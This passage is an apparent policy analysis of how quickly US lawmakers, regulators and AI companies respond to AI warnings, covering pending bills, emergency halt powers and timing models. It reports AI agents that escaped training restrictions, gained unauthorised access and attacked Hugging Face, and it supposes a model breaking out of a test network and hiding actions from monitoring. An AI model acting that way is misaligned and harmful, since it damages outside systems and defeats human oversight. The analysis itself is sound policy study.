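OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own work before the government required anything of them. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to establish that its agents were behind it, and then moved to contain them. Its two-week pause affected training meant to prepare its latest models for release. Anthropic's pauses came after it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

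OpenAI responded faster to the next incident, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company stopped that run and, within five days, said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The only public body to respond nearly as quickly was the Commerce Department in June.

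The companies had strong reasons of their own to stop, because they could not be sure of controlling their agents and another attack could have brought lawsuits or a letter like the one Anthropic received. But each company decided what its pause covered and when to end it. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders had no power to test that judgment. On 1 December, 67 days after the September pause became public, AISI reported its test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series. Work on the series had therefore either continued in some form or resumed by then.

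A pause by one company also does little if its competitors carry on. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### What held Congress back

The Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools, job training and safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how Obernolte and Trahan split it so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Eleven bills containing most of the package got through the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", was still hoping for a first hearing two months after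 the attack. Splitting the package let its least controversial parts advance but left behind the part most relevant to catastrophic risk.

Some House Democrats have considered a special committee on AI to get around this problem. But some of the members who will lead the existing committees in 2027 have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

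The hardest disagreement was over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group already thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would freeze state rules on building models for three years and, according to Trahan's office, federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

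The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this so that a state law would still apply if it protected people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had published a summary of the new version but not its full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

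Many companies want a federal law mainly because it would give them a single national rulebook, so they may see little reason to support one that leaves stricter state laws in place. Opponents of preemption argue that a weak federal law could be worse than none if it cancelled better state laws, especially when Congress would need years to strengthen it. Both positions are reasonable, and a compromise would need to offer industry something other than a single rulebook. One possibility is a federal minimum standard that also lets a company satisfy several states with the same audit and incident report.

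The House was away for much of the autumn because of the elections, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer's AI legislation before then. Since the election, Democrats have had less reason to help them, because they can wait a few weeks and write the bill themselves in the new Congress, where they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. However, sponsors will then have to reintroduce every pending bill. If the FRONTIER Act moved as quickly after reintroduction as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did, it would become law in about May 2027, ten months after the attack. This comparison is optimistic because few companies fought the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

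Competition with China also worked against safety rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said it was the argument he heard against them. A rule that stopped American companies from training stronger models could help Chinese companies catch up, but the argument is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which take up little of a large developer's time. Liccardo's answer was to work with China on shared safety tests and ways to verify them, and he planned a bill to let American laboratories and universities do so.

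Trump's opposition may matter even more in the new Congress than in the old one. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate, and about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The White House has even opposed safety legislation from its own party. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the bill passed a Utah House committee with no votes against it and then died in the state Senate.

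The administration was willing to control AI companies, since it had forced one to withdraw its best model, but it seems to have preferred powers it could use or drop at will. Supporters can argue that the technology changes faster than a statute can. Kessler told Congress he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". But whoever is president can leave these powers unused if they see no danger.

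### Where the bills stood in December

None of the main federal bills on AI safety had become law by 2 December.

| Bill | Main purpose | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports for the largest developers | No vote by the full House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A technical ability to shut AI systems down | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
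| Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act | Research, education, workforce and other subjects | Passed the House Science Committee in July; none had reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Liability for operators and developers whose agents hack others | Proposed |
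| Chip export bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act | Tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips | Candidates for the annual defence act |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Energy permits, and protection of consumers from data centre costs | The Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance it; a final vote is pending |

The bills closest to passing are about chips and electricity. The chip bills gained support from a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at a data centre company that already faced allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

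Within a month of the first report of the scandal, the House leaders of both parties had backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence act. The Hugging Face attack produced no comparable agreement in more than four months. Fear of China helped the chip bills, although it slowed the safety bills. The chip bills could also be passed as part of the defence act, and members had written several of them long before the scandal.

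The incoming majority may be better prepared for the next incident. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is supposed to assess the causes of serious AI failures and advise Congress quickly. The caucus cannot compel companies to answer, but the new committee chairs will have subpoena power, and many have promised investigations. Congress may therefore obtain evidence from AI companies in 2027, well before it passes a law.

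### The November rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to stop this. Such rules take effect before the agency considers public comments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected the rule to apply from its publication on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January.

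The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip capability, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips may also need permission before renting that much capacity to such a company. Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the centre will not disclose this, they must resolve the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a 90-day transition period for existing arrangements.

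The new rule took legal force three days after its release, which is very quick for a regulation that affects data centres around the world, but the problem it addressed was old. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the problem to an October 2023 rule that banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China but did not say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. Counting from that rule, closing the gap took 37 months. The new rule appeared 18 days after the Nvidia story broke, but officials had probably been working on the 132-page document that came with it for much longer.

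Its legal basis is disputed for much the same reason as the Fable 5 order's. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It now says the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along, which could expose companies to penalties for deals they thought were legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. BIS also said the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

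The rule could slow Chinese developers and so reduce one of the pressures that American companies cite for moving fast. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. An American company ran those agents for its own test, and neither the November rule nor the June letter set requirements for how developers test or contain models before release.

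## Preparing decisions before the evidence arrives

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 within days because Congress had already passed a law that officials could stretch to cover it. Governments can also prepare deliberately. Any step they finish before the first warning adds nothing to policy latency, although the work takes just as long and officials have to do it without knowing exactly what the evidence will show.

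### Conditions written in advance

A trigger clause imposes a duty or opens a power when a stated condition occurs. It shortens the decision lag because legislators argue about the response before they know which company it will hurt. American air pollution law, for example, requires states with polluted areas to include contingency measures in their clean-up plans. If an area misses its target, the measures take effect without another decision by the state or the EPA.

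The EU AI Act also has a trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and stricter duties apply without a new vote. The amount of computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A test of what the model can do would be a better guide, though the company could dispute the result.

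Legislators can back out when a trigger takes effect. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months and later softened them four times. But each change required a new law, so the obstacles that slow Congress also give a statutory trigger some protection.

The voluntary version is an "if-then commitment". A company promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

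Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, when it said it would pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Before the change, Anthropic had never announced a pause under the pledge.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But a close race is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners, so the new policy removes the promise when outsiders would most want to rely on it. OpenAI's policy has had a similar exception since April 2025, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 show that a company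 can stop without a pledge, though on terms it chooses.

### Learning of incidents sooner

Mandatory incident reporting shortens the recognition lag, since officials can't respond to an incident they don't know about. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will require a report within 72 hours.

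The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it under that part of the law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement. It would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

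Anthropic has also proposed a reporting duty, in a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says the draft covers models that break containment and get into outside systems. thezvi includes his statement in a critical post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything because it fell below the draft's damage threshold. The objection seems right about the power to halt a model but, if Cimino describes the draft accurately, wrong about reporting.

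Reports are of little use if nobody can assess them. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyberattack test, and a government that started hiring experts after an incident would have to wait at least that long. A standing body already has the staff and test methods, but it can still fail if companies refuse it access or ministers ignore its advice. Reporting also depends on companies noticing what their own agents do, and the EU's Henna Virkkunen says they sometimes don't.

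### Ready drafts and expiry dates

A bill or treaty text that experts have already written shortens the decision lag. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) describes two House bills that members proposed within days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Its sponsors could respond quickly because they had already drafted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development, has published a draft agreement that governments could use as a starting point for a treaty.

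A draft prepared in advance may also preserve an outdated compromise. thezvi complains that Anthropic was still offering weak terms in September, after the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for regulation. Hashim (2026) fears in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that passing such a bill could close the policy window and prevent stronger rules later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

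Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, limit the harm a mistaken law can do, so legislators may be willing to act on weaker evidence. But Congress can renew a bad law out of habit, as it did with parts of the PATRIOT Act. It can also let a useful one lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend a programme that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists, but the Senate did not act in time. Federal inspectors lost their authority, and Congress had still not restored it two years later.

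### Three proposed emergency powers

Where a precise trigger is hard to write, legislators can give an official the power to judge when an emergency exists. This shortens both the decision and implementation lags, because an order can bind a company on the day it arrives. But the official may still hesitate. American aviation regulators could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first fatal crash, in October 2018. That December, their own analysis estimated that without a fix the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let it keep flying until March 2019, when they grounded it three days after a second crash killed 157 people.

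Three proposals would create such a power for AI. A Senate draft would also let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but its details were less settled. The table describes Anthropic's draft as leaked, and the company has since promised to revise parts of that draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
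| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence needed | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An incident that has already happened outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |
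| When a halt starts | When the company receives the order | When the order tells the company to act | When the judge orders it |
| Review | Agency hearing first; court review after a final order | Reconsideration by the secretary within five days of a request; appeal to a federal court | The judge considers the evidence before any halt |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None in the bill | Depends on the judge's order |

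The FRONTIER Act grants the broadest power, because it covers development and internal use as well as release. The shutdown measures listed in the Kill Switch Act would stop a system from running or cut off its users, but none mentions training. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under the Kill Switch Act. Wilful violations of a FRONTIER order could also bring up to ten years in prison.

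All three proposals make a power available without requiring anyone to use it. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint secretaries who never issue an order. Congress could instead make an evaluator's finding halt a model for a week unless the secretary lifted the halt. That would give a private evaluator a great deal of power over a company, which is probably why none of the proposals does it.

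### One test result under each bill

Suppose each bill were already law, and a large AI company had finished a model that it used only internally. An outside evaluator finds that in 4 of 100 test runs, the model breaks out of its test network and takes over a copy of the software that runs a power grid. The model has harmed nobody so far, but the evaluator concludes that a real escape is likely soon, that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that the company's safeguards would not stop it.

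Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order on day 3 without a full technical assessment, and without hearing from the company first if there was no time. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary 30 days from that request to rule. A company that used all 10 days might wait until day 43 for a ruling. The provisional order would lapse by day 48 unless the secretary replaced it with a final one. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until then, so the halt could last more than six weeks before a judge examined the evidence.

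The Kill Switch Act would not allow an order based on this evidence, because it excludes incidents in red-teaming and other structured testing. If the model hid an action from the company's monitoring during ordinary work on day 20, that would count even if it did no damage. But the company would have 15 days to report it, so officials might not know until day 35. They could then order a shutdown immediately, and a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The Hugging Face attack would be a harder case, because the agents attacked a company outside the test they were taking.

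Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would again report within 72 hours. If Commerce took two days to prepare its petition and the judge took two more to rule, the halt would begin on day 7. The judge could also refuse to order the halt, which matters more than the four extra days. The company could argue that a break-in on a copied network does not prove imminent danger, and Commerce would have to answer largely with evidence from an evaluator the company had chosen. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company could also pay the evaluator.

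Cimino compares this process to urgent workplace safety cases, in which the US Labor Department can ask a judge to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. The judge can grant a short order before hearing from the employer. thezvi replies that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas losing control of an advanced AI could be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and the company to be able to challenge the decision in court soon afterward. The FRONTIER Act allows the immediate takedown but delays the court challenge. It would be better to let the secretary act immediately and require a judge to review the order within about ten days, because a wrongful halt would be short and a dangerous model would not keep running during the review.

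Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That depends on which existing powers the government would keep. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the draft would stop any other federal agency or officer from halting a model independently. Cimino says it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If Cimino is right, the government would keep the tool it used against Fable 5, and Hashim's objection would be much weaker. The FRONTIER Act would also make its own emergency power the only federal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

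### When the thresholds go stale

A trigger set in advance may no longer fit the technology by the time it is needed. The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would review that number at least every two years, but could only raise it. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a model as dangerous as one just above today's threshold would need only about a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover it.

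Raising the threshold could spare companies whose models had fallen well behind the frontier, and the strongest models will probably exceed it for some time. But officials should be able to lower it as well as raise it, as the European Commission can with its own threshold. Lowering it would meet opposition. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that a lower threshold for frontier models would hit much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). One answer is to pair a low computing threshold with duties that cost companies little, such as reporting incidents, and reserve audits for the largest companies.

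Cimino says Anthropic took the figures for the damage threshold from California law and agrees that it is probably time to reconsider them. California wrote that law before AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Officials can now use that incident to check whether a proposed threshold is too high.

### False alarms and abuse of power

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose evaluators examine 40 models a year, and one is dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, it will produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.95 false ones a year, so about two in three alarms would be false.

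A halt that cost $5 billion and would prevent the disaster could still be worthwhile, because its expected benefit would exceed its cost if the disaster would cost more than about $16 billion. That is far above the $1 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so a complete halt would often be excessive for harms near the threshold. The bill lets the secretary restrict only certain users or uses, which would cost less, and requires the secretary to lift the order when the danger has passed. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why officials should be able to respond in stages and repeat a test before extending an order.

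Governments could also use an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. According to Just Security, some people suspected that the June order was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, claiming it punished protected speech. Parloff reported for Lawfare that a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction. This supports Anthropic's view that courts should have a meaningful role.

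There is still a case for giving governments a formal emergency power, because they have already shown that they will improvise one. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and notice to Congress within three days, and it would forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. That would be a clear improvement on a private letter. But the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a halt for weeks.

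### Evidence shaped to avoid the trigger

If a bad test result can stop a product, a company has a reason to look for a lenient tester. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators register without a licence, and Bullock warns that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Cimino says Anthropic is considering ways to prevent this. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be licensed and let officials order extra assessments, but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

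There is good evidence that this choice matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI evaluations are less standardised than pollution readings, but Congress could copy all three changes.

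A company might also avoid looking for dangerous capabilities. The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing reduces that temptation, because a company can discover a problem without risking an immediate shutdown. However, the government then has to wait for the problem to appear outside the test. Another approach is to require safeguards unless tests show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as some companies did voluntarily for biological weapons in 2025. A company would then need to test more to avoid the safeguards, although it would still have a reason to prefer weak tests if it could choose the evaluator.

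## Would evidence from 2026 or later come too late?

The US government forced Fable 5 offline in three days, while a treaty on reactor safety took ten and a half years to enter into force after Chernobyl. Whether a warning that appears now comes too late depends on how soon the danger arrives and which of these routes a government can still use.

### The latest useful date

The latest useful date is the last date on which a warning could appear and still lead to a measure that works before the deadline:

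latest useful date = deadline − policy latency − effect time

The table applies this to four routes and two deadlines, with each latency based on precedent. The Fable 5 order took three days. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months from introduction to its start date. The 41 months for a federal statute that leaves the details to an agency are the 11 months from the TAKE IT DOWN Act's first introduction to its signature, plus 30 months for an average economically significant rule. The treaty figure comes from the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which set rules for how governments run a dangerous industry, as a treaty on frontier AI might.

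The two effect times are almost zero, for stopping a training run, and 17 months, the minimum for a safety rule in Gan's scenario.

| Route | Policy latency | Deadline December 2028, works at once | Deadline December 2028, needs 17 months | Deadline December 2030, works at once | Deadline December 2030, needs 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 3 days | December 2028 | July 2027 | December 2030 | July 2029 |
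| State law | 22 months | February 2027 | September 2025 | February 2029 | September 2027 |
| Federal statute with agency rules | 41 months | July 2025 | February 2024 | July 2027 | February 2026 |
| Treaty | 126 months | June 2018 | January 2017 | June 2020 | January 2019 |

Most of these dates have passed for the 2028 deadline. A warning from December 2026 could still lead to an emergency order, or to a state law that moved as quickly as the RAISE Act and worked immediately. It would be 17 months too late for a federal statute with agency rules. If the deadline were December 2030, a warning by July 2027 would be early enough for the federal route, but only if the resulting measure worked immediately.

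The state and federal figures are optimistic in that they start when a legislator introduces a bill, which leaves out any time officials took to accept the warning. Neither California nor New York lets officials halt a model because it is too dangerous, so even a state law that took effect immediately would have to go further than the existing ones to stop such a model.

Warnings could come later if new rules were made as quickly as in the faster precedents. A state law that took 12 months, as California's SB 53 did, could follow a warning in December 2027 and still meet the 2028 deadline. A federal statute that set out the duties itself, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban did, could follow a warning in January 2028. Leaving the details to an agency therefore adds two and a half years. A treaty that combined the speed of the mine ban with that of the INF inspections would take 21 months,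 so a warning could come as late as March 2027.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast suggests that even December 2028 may be too late a deadline to assume. If the deadline were December 2027, a warning in December 2026 would leave just enough time for a law as fast as SB 53, provided the law worked immediately. A measure that needs 17 months to work would be five months late, even if a government imposed it on the day of the warning.

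### The odds of acting in time

The delay between a warning and a binding rule varies so much that a single date gives a false sense of precision. The following illustration uses invented inputs because there have been too few AI warnings to estimate real ones.

Let T be the time from a warning until a measure works, which is policy latency plus effect time. Suppose that T follows a lognormal distribution, which cannot be negative and allows for some very slow cases. With a median of three years and a spread (sigma) of 0.7, about two-thirds of warnings lead to a working measure after between one and a half and six years. The chance of having one within t years is

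P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/3) / 0.7)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives about 28% for two years and 66% for four.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a crisis coincides with the warning and cuts the median time to a working measure to six months. The chance of a working measure within two years is about 98% with a crisis and 28% without one, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 98%, or about 49%. Within four years, it is about 76%.

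A crisis may also come later. In the third and fourth rows of the table, the crisis starts a separate emergency effort while the ordinary one continues, and whichever succeeds first counts.

| Assumption | Working measure within two years | Working measure within four years |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 28% | 66% |
| 30% chance of a crisis at the time of the warning | 49% | 76% |
| 30% chance of a crisis one year later | 46% | 76% |
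| 30% chance of a crisis 18 months later | 39% | 76% |
| 30% chance of a crisis at the time of the warning, but half of all warnings never lead to a measure | 24% | 38% |

A crisis that comes a year late makes little difference, because most emergency efforts would still finish in the second year. If it came after 18 months, half of them would miss the two-year deadline. The largest difference is in the last row. The lognormal distribution assumes that every warning eventually produces a measure, but most bills in Congress fail. If half of all warnings lead nowhere, extra time cannot raise the chance above 50%.

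The six-month median also applies only if the measure works quickly, as a halt would. Even in a crisis, a safety rule could not work within six months if companies needed 17 months of research to comply.

### Whether the clearest evidence comes last

People who want governments to act now often argue that waiting for proof is fatal. The only fully convincing proof that an AI can escape human control may be an AI that does so, and by then governments may have weeks left to act instead of years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could become vastly more powerful in the several years Congress can take to act. He welcomed policymakers' new openness but worried that their first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

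A late disaster could also make a response harder. If someone used AI to create a severe pandemic, governments would be busy caring for the sick while AI companies might carry on much as before.

More harm does not necessarily persuade people either. In a study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this to only 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage, but to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They were predicting their own reactions before the incidents of 2026, and people may respond differently to real deaths. But their answers suggest that some test results could persuade sceptics more than a disaster that has another explanation.

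The argument against waiting is convincing for statutes and treaties. It is weaker for emergency orders, because a government that already has the power to stop a model can act on evidence that arrives very late. In Gan's scenario, rapid progress lasts 18 months, and three-quarters of the accumulated danger comes in the last three. The chance that a catastrophe has happened is about 29% at the start of those three months and 75% by the end, so a halt at the start could still prevent much of the risk. The halt would have to cover use of the existing model as well as training of the next one, because half of the danger in the scenario comes from models already in operation.

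Evidence can also come from a system other than the one that causes the catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as a preview. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's judgment, and he gives no probability. If he is right, the damage could come between March and September 2027. A law introduced in December 2026 that moved as fast as SB 53 would not yet be in effect. Governments would probably survive such an attack, so a law that came too late for it could still help against worse ones.

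Waiting for clear proof therefore makes sense only if someone can act on it within days. A government that postpones both the law and the emergency power is relying on a warning to come early enough for it to pass ordinary legislation.

### How much time pacing could buy

Governments and companies can also try to postpone the deadline by slowing AI development, which Amodei calls "pacing the frontier". He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make the models more reliable. The extra time would also help legislators. In the illustration without a crisis, extending a two-year deadline by one year raises the chance of acting in time from 28% to 50%, and extending it by two years raises the chance to 66%.

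Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models for signs of future danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do have faults that researchers can examine, so a year gained now may be more useful than a year gained then. If so, it may not be too late. But this conclusion suits his company, which spent the intervening years building stronger models, and he does not measure how much more useful safety research has become.

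The value of a pause depends heavily on that number. In one of Gan's calculations, developers stop advancing for 12 months at the start of the dangerous period. They continue their usual safety research but add no computing power. The chance of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − exp[−(w + 1.386e^(−12σ))]

where σ measures how much each month of safety research reduces later danger, and w is the small risk from existing models during the pause. Gan sets σ at 0.086, which means that each month removes 8.3% of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If the research is half as productive, the same formula gives about 57%. If it achieves nothing, the result is 76%, slightly worse than no pause.

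Gan chose σ to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate of what strict outside risk assessments would achieve, so the 40% is not independent evidence that a pause works. The calculation is more useful for showing how quickly the benefit shrinks if that estimate is too high.

Slowing down could even backfire. One proposal would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Gan considers a version that cuts this share from 50% to 7.7%, which delays the final milestone by a year. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer operating each dangerous model. Few people expect safety research to achieve nothing, but the result shows why a pacing rule should require companies to use the time for safety work.

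Under a more drastic plan, developers would put all their computing power into safety research for a year and most of it for the next 18 months. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would lower the chance of catastrophe further, to 2%. But customers would get no service for those 30 months, so no company is likely to adopt the plan voluntarily.

### What the current proposals would delay

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that finished a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could make this wait much longer.

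The delay to dangerous AI would be fairly short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement and starts in January 2027, which is too soon for any federal law. In the illustration without a crisis, two more months raise the chance of acting in time only from 28% to 32%.

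Anthropic's voluntary steps gain even less time. It will try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if companies keep it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland's model estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. The extra security work could still reduce the risk from the AI model whose training was delayed.

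Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make a superintelligent system safe, and a better legislative timetable would not settle that.

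China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. An American slowdown might therefore provide the first of Amodei's extra years, but the second would probably require an agreement with China.

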